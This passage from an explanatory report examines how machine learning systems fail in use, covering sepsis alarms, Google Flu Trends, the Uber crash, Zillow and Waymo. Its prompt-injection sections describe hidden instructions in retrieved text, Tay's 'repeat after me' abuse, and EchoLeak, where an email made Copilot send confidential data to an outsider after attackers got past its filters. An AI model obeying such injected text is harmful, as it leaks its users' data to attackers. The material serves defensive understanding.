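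On harder images, adversarial training clearly reduces accuracy when there is no attack. In 2018 Madry and colleagues reported results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with changes of up to eight brightness levels per pixel. Adversarial training lowered a network's accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the network still got only 45.8% right under a strong attack. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% under attack on the same task and about 94% on unaltered photographs, where the best ordinary classifiers already exceeded 99%.

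These figures change the break-even points given by Raff and colleagues' formulas, which assume that a robust model has the same error rate on attacks as on ordinary inputs. Madry's network got 54.2% of attacks wrong, but only 12.7% of ordinary inputs. If 1% of inputs are attacks and every attack fools the unprotected network, protection is worthwhile under Raff's assumption once a successful attack does as much harm as 9 ordinary mistakes, but the measured error rate on attacks raises that threshold to 17.

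A buyer should also be wary of a defence's published score. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that defences their inventors reported as strong have repeatedly failed when attacked by independent researchers who knew how the defences worked.

### Instructions hidden in retrieved text

Many systems built on language models fetch outside text, such as web pages, emails or patients' notes, and use it to carry out a user's request. Their designers intend that text to serve only as information, but in prompt injection, someone puts an instruction into it and the model follows the instruction. For example, a referral letter might contain a sentence telling a hospital's summarising assistant to describe the patient as urgent. An attacker can do this without calculating weights or having access to the training data, as long as the system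 reads the text. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* considers this risk often more pressing than data poisoning for tools that retrieve documents or act on a user's behalf.

Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that language models have no built-in division between data and instructions. A model receives the user's request and the retrieved text as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. The agency therefore warns that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be. The advice dates from 8 December 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature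 of AI prompt injection*.

Two weeks later OpenAI reached much the same conclusion about ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser, which can click and type for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an automated search for weaknesses, so that the company can fix them before criminals use them. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". According to Gizmodo, OpenAI also said it expected to keep reducing the risk in practice.

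OpenAI sells the browser, which makes its admission more credible but means that its optimism about reducing the risk needs outside evidence. Both statements can be true. A browser that resisted 99.9% of injected instructions would be a great improvement on one that resisted 90%, but if its users encountered a million such instructions, a thousand would still succeed.

The NCSC recommends treating injection as a risk that remains after every precaution. The Record reports the agency's comparison with a "confused deputy", a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The practical response is to limit what the program may do. An assistant that can read letters but can't send messages or change records will do less damage if it follows an attacker's instructions. It will also be less useful, and the NCSC cites one proposed solution whose author conceded that it would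 "massively limit" what AI agents can do.

### From laboratory attacks to real ones

An experiment of this kind can show that someone with a certain kind of access can cause a certain failure, but not how often anyone tries, because the experimenters play the attacker.

To find real cases of the attack whose cost they had estimated, Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for sites where both the owner and the images had changed. In the smaller dataset they found one clear match, which belonged to a domain reseller that returned an advertisement for every image request. In LAION-400M, about 4.2 million sites had at least one altered image. The researchers checked a few thousand of these sites and found nothing malicious.

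This is only mildly reassuring. If a random check of 3,000 sites had found no attack, up to 0.1% of all the sites, or about 4,200, could still be hostile. The search also covered only one method of attack and ended in 2022. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset when they wrote, but a backdoor that nobody has triggered would leave little to report.

Attacks on finished models are easier to observe than attacks on training data, and most seem to be crude, like the blurred logos on phishing pages. Evtimov and colleagues, who had full access to the software, examined machine learning systems with millions of users. They judged unsophisticated attacks more probable than carefully calculated ones, and just as hard to stop. Real attackers usually can't make tiny changes to a model's numerical inputs, and they don't have to keep their changes small. A defence against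 small changes therefore doesn't guarantee protection against the attacks a deployed system is most likely to face.

Attackers' attempts also suggest that attacks are harder than laboratory success rates imply. Even with complete knowledge of a system, attackers seldom succeeded on the first try. Objects designed to fool a camera worked in some frames of a video but not in others.

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on machine learning attacks or defences published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks and 80% used standard benchmark data, although many companies rely on simpler models inside larger systems. The number of published attacks is therefore a poor guide to which deployed models are at risk.

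The error rates from these experiments are for tests in which every input is an attack. If only one digit in 1,000 were hostile, the model that misclassified 99% of altered 3s and 7s would have an overall error rate of 1.7% instead of 1.6%. Someone who monitored only the overall rate would see nothing wrong, although nearly every attack had succeeded.

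## Studies of systems in use

Many of the best studies of models in use are about the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm that comes with Epic's hospital records software. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care.

### The first version at Michigan

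Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from 405,000 patient encounters (visits or hospital stays), according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The software calculates a score from 0 to 100 as a weighted sum of entries in each patient's record and updates it several times an hour. Epic's own documents put the AUROC at 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

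*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, it flagged 6,971 hospitalisations but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases (1,709). Only 12% of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis.

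Staff were already treating most of the patients whom the model correctly flagged. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, so a nurse would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one whom the alarm might have helped.

Epic disputed the study. It said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had ignored the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

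The argument about the threshold is weak because Michigan's threshold was within the range that Epic recommended, and a higher one would have caught even fewer cases. The choice of threshold also doesn't affect the AUROC. Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger, because finding them could save lives. Whether that justifies 38 checks for each patient found depends on how much time the nurses have.

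### Why Epic and Michigan got different figures

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, blamed the labels for the tool's poor accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh thought Epic's definition had little clinical value, but he did not think the company had made a mistake in its analysis.

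The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the score rises. Some hours later the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis, and the model appears to have predicted it. Unlike the leaked data in the civil war studies, the order is already in the record when the software computes the score, but the resulting alarm only reflects what the doctor already suspected.

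Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. They took an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alarms that are correct |
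|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

All three rows describe the same model at the same hospital. Its AUROC ranges from slightly worse than guessing to better than Epic advertised, depending on which scores the researcher counts. The choice of scores alone could therefore explain the gap between 0.63 and 0.83, though differences between Michigan's patients and those in Epic's data may have contributed.

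The fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47 overstates the effect of using clinicians' orders as inputs, because early scores also rely on less information. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored the orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If the lack of early information lowered both models' AUROC equally, it accounts for 0.09 of the 0.15 that Epic's model lost. The remaining 0.06 is a rough estimate of what the orders had contributed.

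### The first version at other hospitals

The Epic sepsis model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

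Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied the model's alarms in two public emergency departments in Houston. Among patients who had both an alarm and sepsis, half the alarms came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero. Most of the patients were Hispanic or Black, and the researchers think that racial differences between these patients and those in Epic's original data probably affected the alarm's accuracy. They did not report accuracy for each group, so this explanation is untested.

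### The second version

Epic released a redesigned model in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees instead of a weighted sum, and it adopts Sepsis-3, the current international definition of sepsis. Hospitals can also tune it on their own past records. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems just after the updated model went into use. All four systems had tuned the model. To compare them, the researchers set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

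| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alarms that are correct (PPV) | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time the results supported the vendor's claim. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests, and only Michigan's result was below that range, by 0.01.

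Most alarms were false, even at MetroHealth, which had the best AUROC but the lowest rate of sepsis. If MetroHealth had Oregon's rate and the model kept its sensitivity and specificity, about half the alarms would be correct instead of a fifth.

Copying another hospital's threshold is risky. At Michigan, a threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of cases, and at Emory, a threshold of 14 would produce many more false alarms. Even after tuning, a score of 30 evidently did not mean the same thing at every hospital.

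The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before staff had a blood count, because Epic advises that the model's scores are unreliable for them. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Leaving them out is defensible, because no alarm could have given hours of warning. But a hospital that reads "60%" may not realise that the figure could exclude nearly a third of its cases.

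### What the redesign repaired

The four health systems kept computing the first version's scores in the background, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second version did better at all four systems. However, the study defined cases by Sepsis-3, and only the second version was trained with that definition, which may account for some of its lead.

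The old model reached 0.84 at one of these health systems, slightly above the top of Epic's advertised range. Both that figure and Michigan's 0.63 depend on the conditions of the evaluation as well as on the model.

The redesign seems to have greatly reduced the problem of alarms that repeat a doctor's suspicion. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians acted, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues, who tested the second version at nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system, also report no significant loss, but in one of their analyses, which used only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Average precision rose at the same time, so the restriction may also have changed which patients they were comparing.

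The labels are better but still depend on what staff do. Under Sepsis-3, as these studies apply it, an infection counts as suspected only if someone ordered a culture and antibiotics. If nobody recognises or treats a case, the patient is labelled as free of sepsis, and a correct alarm for that patient is scored as false. Singh's objection to the first version still applies in part.

Local tuning should help with differences between hospitals, but nobody has measured by how much. Wong, Currey and colleagues say they cannot judge the untuned model because all four systems had tuned theirs. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned version at three hospitals near Boston. Its AUROC was 0.86, in the middle of the range for the tuned versions. This is evidence against a large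 benefit from tuning, but it is weak because the two studies covered different hospitals and patients.

As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

### Which cases and which patients count

Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently, without showing its scores to clinicians, and checked the scores against three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3; SEP-1, the US government's standard for judging hospital quality; and Adult Sepsis Event, a definition for public health surveillance. Average precision is the PPV averaged over all levels of sensitivity.

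| Definition | Cases among 198,494 encounters | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.11 |

Changing only the definition of sepsis moved the AUROC by 0.09, nearly as much as the difference between the best and worst of the four health systems. The choice of measure also matters. The model has its highest AUROC under SEP-1 but its highest average precision under Sepsis-3, partly because Sepsis-3 counts more than twice as many cases.

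The mix of patients also affects the AUROC. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home the same day, and hardly any of them had sepsis. A model can get a high AUROC partly by ranking someone with a sprained ankle below someone with a fever. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. Half of MetroHealth's encounters lasted less than about five hours, which may help explain why the model scored better there than at Michigan.

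### Counting patients or counting alarms

The software issues a new score every 15 minutes, but researchers usually reduce each stay to a single number. Tuttle and colleagues first used a common method, taking the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave the AUROC of 0.86, with six false alarms for every correct one.

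That method hides some of the errors. If a patient sets off false alarms on Monday and Tuesday and develops sepsis on Thursday, the early alarms drop out of the calculation. Patients without sepsis also tend to leave within hours, so they have few chances to set off an alarm.

Tuttle and colleagues then checked, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alarms for every correct one. Hospitals often let staff mute alarms they think are false. When the researchers simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because muting an early false alarm also silenced a later correct one.

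Dutta and colleagues also evaluated individual scores over the next eight hours, but got 0.84. Their model was tuned, which could explain some of the difference. They also seem to have pooled scores from all stages of a stay, while Tuttle and colleagues compared patients who had been in hospital equally long. Most sepsis begins soon after arrival, so scoring new arrivals higher than patients who have been there for days raises a pooled figure, even though nurses already know who has just arrived.

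### Do patients benefit?

An inaccurate model can still help if staff respond well to it. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports on a trial in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital when Epic's alarm was on. The alarm went to pharmacists as well as doctors, which may have mattered as much as the model's scores. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which the model did not get antibiotics to patients sooner.

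Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after one health system introduced an alarm based on the model. Dutta and colleagues doubt this result because the study compared two periods and identified cases by billing codes. For example, a hospital that records 100 severe cases with 20 deaths has a death rate of 20%. If the alarm makes staff more alert and they also record 50 mild cases with two deaths, the rate falls to about 15% even though no lives were saved.

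### Google Flu Trends and ageing models

A model that works well at first can become inaccurate as conditions change. Google Flu Trends, which began in 2008, used Google searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits for flu-like illness. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) reported that the system's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

Lazer and colleagues suspected two causes. The first was that Google had chosen its search terms by comparing 50 million candidates with only 1,152 data points, so some were bound to match by chance. The developers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which is played in winter, when flu is also common. The second was that Google kept changing its search service. If it began suggesting flu-related searches to users, those searches could increase without more people falling ill. They could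 not separate the two causes, partly because Google had not published the search terms.

Google's flu estimates could have been corrected with official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). These figures arrive about two weeks late, but a simple forecast from them was more accurate than Google's estimates, and combining the two was more accurate still. Google's errors tended to persist from week to week, so most of them could be detected from the late figures. These results are good evidence that Google's data had changed or had never measured flu well, but they do not show which assumption failed.

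Models that predict medical risks can deteriorate less noticeably. In 2017, Davis and colleagues reported how models of kidney injury performed over nine years in US veterans' hospitals. The models' AUROC stayed about the same, but they increasingly overstated the risk. Random forests and neural networks kept their risk estimates accurate for longer than regression did, which is evidence against Hand's expectation that change harms complex models more.

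At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues checked the second Epic model every week and found no decline, but they followed it for less than six months.

### A changed population or a broken data feed?

A model's alarms can look the same whether the patients have changed or the software has started sending the model faulty data. A hospital may need to retrain its model if the patients have changed, but retraining on faulty data would make things worse.

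If a laboratory starts reporting lactate in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre, every reading becomes about nine times as large overnight, while pulse and temperature stay the same. A change in the patients usually affects several related measurements and develops over days or weeks. These signs are only a guide, since a new cancer ward can open in a day and a sensor can fail slowly. The hospital should therefore compare some of the model's inputs with the laboratory's original results, because a mismatch means the data feed is at fault.

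Missing values are ambiguous in the same way. If fewer patients have a lactate result, the feed may be losing results or doctors may be ordering fewer tests. The hospital's record of orders can settle the question.

The arrival of COVID-19 is a good example of a real change in patients. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the first Epic model's alarms around each health system's first case:

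| | Patients in hospital | Alarms per day | Share of patients with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If none of the patients who stayed away would have set off an alarm, the daily count would have stayed at 953, or 14% of the 6,634 remaining patients. The count instead rose by 410, and these additional alarms must have come from new or sicker patients. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so many of these alarms may have been correct. Michigan switched its alarms off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

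Monitoring inputs and alarms cannot detect concept shift, so the hospital also needs to follow outcomes. But once staff act on an alarm, the alarm affects those outcomes. If 25 of 100 flagged patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, and treatment prevents ten of those cases, the apparent PPV falls from 25% to 15% even though the alarms helped patients. Alarms can also make the model look more accurate than it is, because a doctor may respond to one by ordering cultures and antibiotics, and these orders help a patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition.

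Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and say that the field has no standard solution to it. Reassuringly, they found that the recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new model's launch. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, warn that the same feedback complicates retraining. A silent test like the one at Mass General Brigham avoids the problem only until the hospital switches the alarm on.

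### When people supply the inputs

Some models work on well-prepared data but not on the data they receive in use. Beede and colleagues (2020) observed 11 Thai clinics where nurses used a Google program to check photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Many nurses worked in rooms they could not darken properly. The program rejected 21% of the 1,838 images from the first six months as too low in quality, and slow internet connections also caused delays.

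It is sensible to reject a poor image rather than risk a wrong guess, but the clinics then had to retake the photograph or refer the patient elsewhere. A test on usable photographs would not reveal that burden. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported in 2022 that the program was about 95% accurate in Thai clinics, so its main difficulty was probably the working conditions rather than the diagnosis.

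Bean and colleagues at Oxford found a larger gap in a randomised trial, first released in 2025, of 1,298 British adults. Participants read descriptions of medical situations and decided what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
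|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group. When tested alone, the models received the full written description, but participants often left out important details and did not always follow correct suggestions. Vafa and colleagues' formula for accuracy in use accounts for which questions people choose to ask. This trial shows that people may also leave out necessary information when they ask the right question.

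The participants were not ill, and sick people might describe their symptoms more or less carefully. The three models dated from 2024, and a newer one might ask better follow-up questions, but a high score when given complete descriptions would not be evidence that it does.

### Systems that held up

Researchers and journalists have more reason to write about a surprising failure than about a model that works as promised, so successful cases deserve attention. Duke University's health system developed Sepsis Watch, a neural network that predicts sepsis. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on 205,005 emergency encounters at Summa Health, a community health system, in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (2025). The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites.

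This is strong evidence that a sepsis model can work outside the place that built it. The evidence that Sepsis Watch is better than Epic's second version is weaker, because emergency departments are an easier setting. In Dutta and colleagues' study, Epic's model predicted sepsis over the next eight hours with an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The average precision of Sepsis Watch was 0.18 to 0.25, so many of its alarms would still be false.

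The best evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program first scored the mammograms and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read those with the highest scores, and one read the rest. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the other group. The AI group required 44% fewer readings and had almost the same rate of false alarms.

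Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers does not by itself establish a benefit. The researchers therefore also counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds, and found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse.

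Random assignment makes MASAI much more convincing than a comparison of two periods. Radiologists also continued to read every image, so the program's mistakes did not go straight to the patient. But the trial used one program and one type of mammography machine in one country. It is good evidence that the program worked there, but it provides little evidence of how the program would perform with a different machine.

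### Several causes at once

Most of these studies cannot isolate the effect of one broken assumption. The first Epic model had labels from billing codes, inputs that reflected doctors' suspicions, and data from only a few health systems. The second version changed the labels, inputs, algorithm and tuning together. It performed better, so at least one correction helped, but comparing the two versions doesn't show how much each change contributed. The evidence is strongest for the use of doctors' orders, because Kamran and colleagues varied the timing but kept the model and hospital the same.

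These studies also overrepresent large teaching hospitals with their own data scientists. Such hospitals treat sicker patients, for whom the Epic model works less well, so the published results may understate how well it works at smaller hospitals. But smaller hospitals may also be less able to tune the model or notice when it fails.

Hospitals could separate some of the causes without risk to patients. The four health systems in the 2026 study ran the old and new versions side by side and showed staff the scores of only one. With Epic's help, they could do the same with tuned and untuned copies of the new version, or with copies trained with and without medication data. The two copies in each pair would differ in only one respect and would score the same patients.

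## Investigations of single failures and collections of incidents

When a system fails badly enough, investigators may see records that researchers rarely get, such as a car's sensor log or a company's account of its own losses. They can sometimes trace the failure to one assumption, then ask whether it was false in deployment and whether correcting it restored performance or probably would have.

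### Uber's test car in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated for 20 months. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software's design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

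The software classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following a traffic lane. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing from the person's movement, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. It never classified this woman as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her classification, it discarded her past positions.

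| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
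| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because false alarms might make the car brake hard for no reason. The operator was supposed to step in, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. She had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

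The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it test more cars. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggest that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

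The false assumption is easy to identify. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Some evidence also suggests that correcting the assumption would have prevented the crash. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her.

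However, Uber ran that simulation itself, and the newer software differed in several ways. It could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere, it kept an object's past positions after reclassifying it, and it classified the woman correctly. Any of these changes might have been enough to change the outcome, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of the assumption about jaywalkers.

That assumption was also a rule in the design, rather than something a model learned from unrepresentative data. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The death resulted at least as much from failures of staffing and supervision as from assumptions about what the car would meet.

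### Zillow's price forecasts

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell them. The business, Zillow Offers, depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead, according to a shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire. It aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even. On a call with investors, Zillow Group said that it had tested the forecasts on historical data and in simulations. Such tests are informative only if future prices behave like past ones.

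The pandemic briefly froze the housing market, and then prices rose faster than ever before. Zillow's average return per home fell from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. It was also buying homes much faster than it could sell them. Michigan Public (2021) reported 9,680 purchases and 3,032 sales in the third quarter.

In November 2021 Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-flipping business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It reduced the stated value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to US regulators, listed $407.9 million of such write-downs for the whole year. The Real Deal's *Zillow reports 880m loss on failed home flipping business* (2022) put the average loss at about $25,000 per home sold,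 before interest.

A margin of 2 points can be enough even when estimates for individual homes are off by much more, as long as the errors are independent. Zillow's public estimates of what homes are currently worth have a median error of 7.26% for homes that are not for sale, according to the annual report. If the errors on 10,000 homes were independent, they would mostly cancel, and the average error would be only about 0.1%. But a wrong forecast for the whole market pushes every home's error in the same direction. Buying more homes then increases the total loss without reducing the average error.

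In its filings, Zillow blames unpredictable prices and the limits on how fast it could renovate and resell homes. Investors who sued the company gave a different account, which is summarised in court orders that Zillow Group (2026) attached to a petition to the US Supreme Court. They allege that Zillow was falling behind its competitors and started "Project Ketchup" to buy homes faster. They say managers then raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. They also say Zillow cut contractors' rates, so that many contractors turned down work and unfinished homes piled up.

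No court has found that these allegations are true. KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action* reports that Zillow's lawyers denied fraud. Bishop's (2026) *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit* reports that the company agreed to settle, subject to court approval. If the court approves, there will be no trial to establish what happened.

The size of the loss can't settle the dispute, because raising an offer by 7% would turn a purchase that should break even into a loss of about the size Zillow expected. The unexpectedly large gain in the second quarter is better evidence of bad forecasts, since overpaying for homes would have reduced it. Someone with Zillow's records could distinguish between the two explanations by comparing the algorithm's original offers with the eventual sale prices.

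Zillow itself identified the assumption and said it had been false. But it closed the business instead of correcting the forecasts, so nobody knows whether a better model would have saved it. Opendoor, a competitor that kept buying homes, lost more than $1 billion in 2022 when the housing market weakened, which suggests that other companies had the same forecasting problem. If the investors are right, though, Zillow's management made its losses considerably worse.

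### Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). The company already ran XiaoIce, a chatbot with about 40 million users in China, but that experience was not a good test for Tay, because Tay's users were a different population on a different network, and some of them wanted it to misbehave.

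Microsoft expected some users to abuse its Tay chatbot but wrongly assumed that its preparations covered what they would try. PCWorld's *Microsoft deeply sorry Tay chatbot will bring it back when vulnerability fixed* quotes Peter Lee, the executive who wrote the apology, as saying that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

Lee didn't explain how the attack worked. According to PCWorld, many people believed that users told Tay to "repeat after me", and that it both parroted the phrases and learned them. People often cite Tay as an example of data poisoning, but this is correct only if Tay learned from what users typed. If it only repeated their phrases, the users had found a bad input without affecting any training data, and removing the command would have stopped the abuse. A bot that learns from strangers also needs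 some control over what it learns.

Tay's failure in less than a day on a public network is therefore good evidence that the assumption was false. It provides little evidence about how to fix the problem, because Microsoft never put Tay back on Twitter, apart from a brief reappearance a week later, so there was no corrected version to compare with the original.

### Waymo's cars in a power failure

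On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Some driverless taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service.

Waymo published its own explanation a few days later. Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, so the designers had anticipated this situation. But the cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, when it had fewer cars.

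The failed assumption seems to have been that requests would arrive independently. In an invented example, 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours on average, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. On average, about four requests are open at once, and ten staff would be enough more than 99% of the time. If a power cut makes 300 cars ask for help within a minute, the last car waits about a quarter of an hour, because ten staff can answer only 20 requests a minute. Testing a single car at a junction where the traffic lights are out would not reveal this problem.

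Waymo promised an update that would tell its cars about power cuts so they could act more decisively. That might well help, but only another large outage would properly test it. More remote staff on duty would also have shortened the queue, so this was partly a staffing failure. The evidence comes mostly from Waymo, which has an interest in presenting the stoppage as an excess of caution.

In a separate case, people outside the company could check whether a correction worked. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had 19 times illegally passed school buses stopped for children. Waymo updated its software and filed a recall covering about 3,000 cars. (A software recall can simply be an update sent over the internet.) But the district reported further violations after Waymo said it had made changes, so the company had either misidentified the fault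 or corrected only part of it. Waymo's diagnosis would have looked much more convincing if the district had stopped counting when the company announced a fix.

### An email that gave orders

In June 2025, the company Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email that hid instructions for Copilot in ordinary-looking text. When the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send confidential information to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything.

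This was prompt injection, and the design relied on Copilot never obeying retrieved text. Microsoft had filters to catch hidden instructions, but the researchers got past them. Microsoft then fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers.

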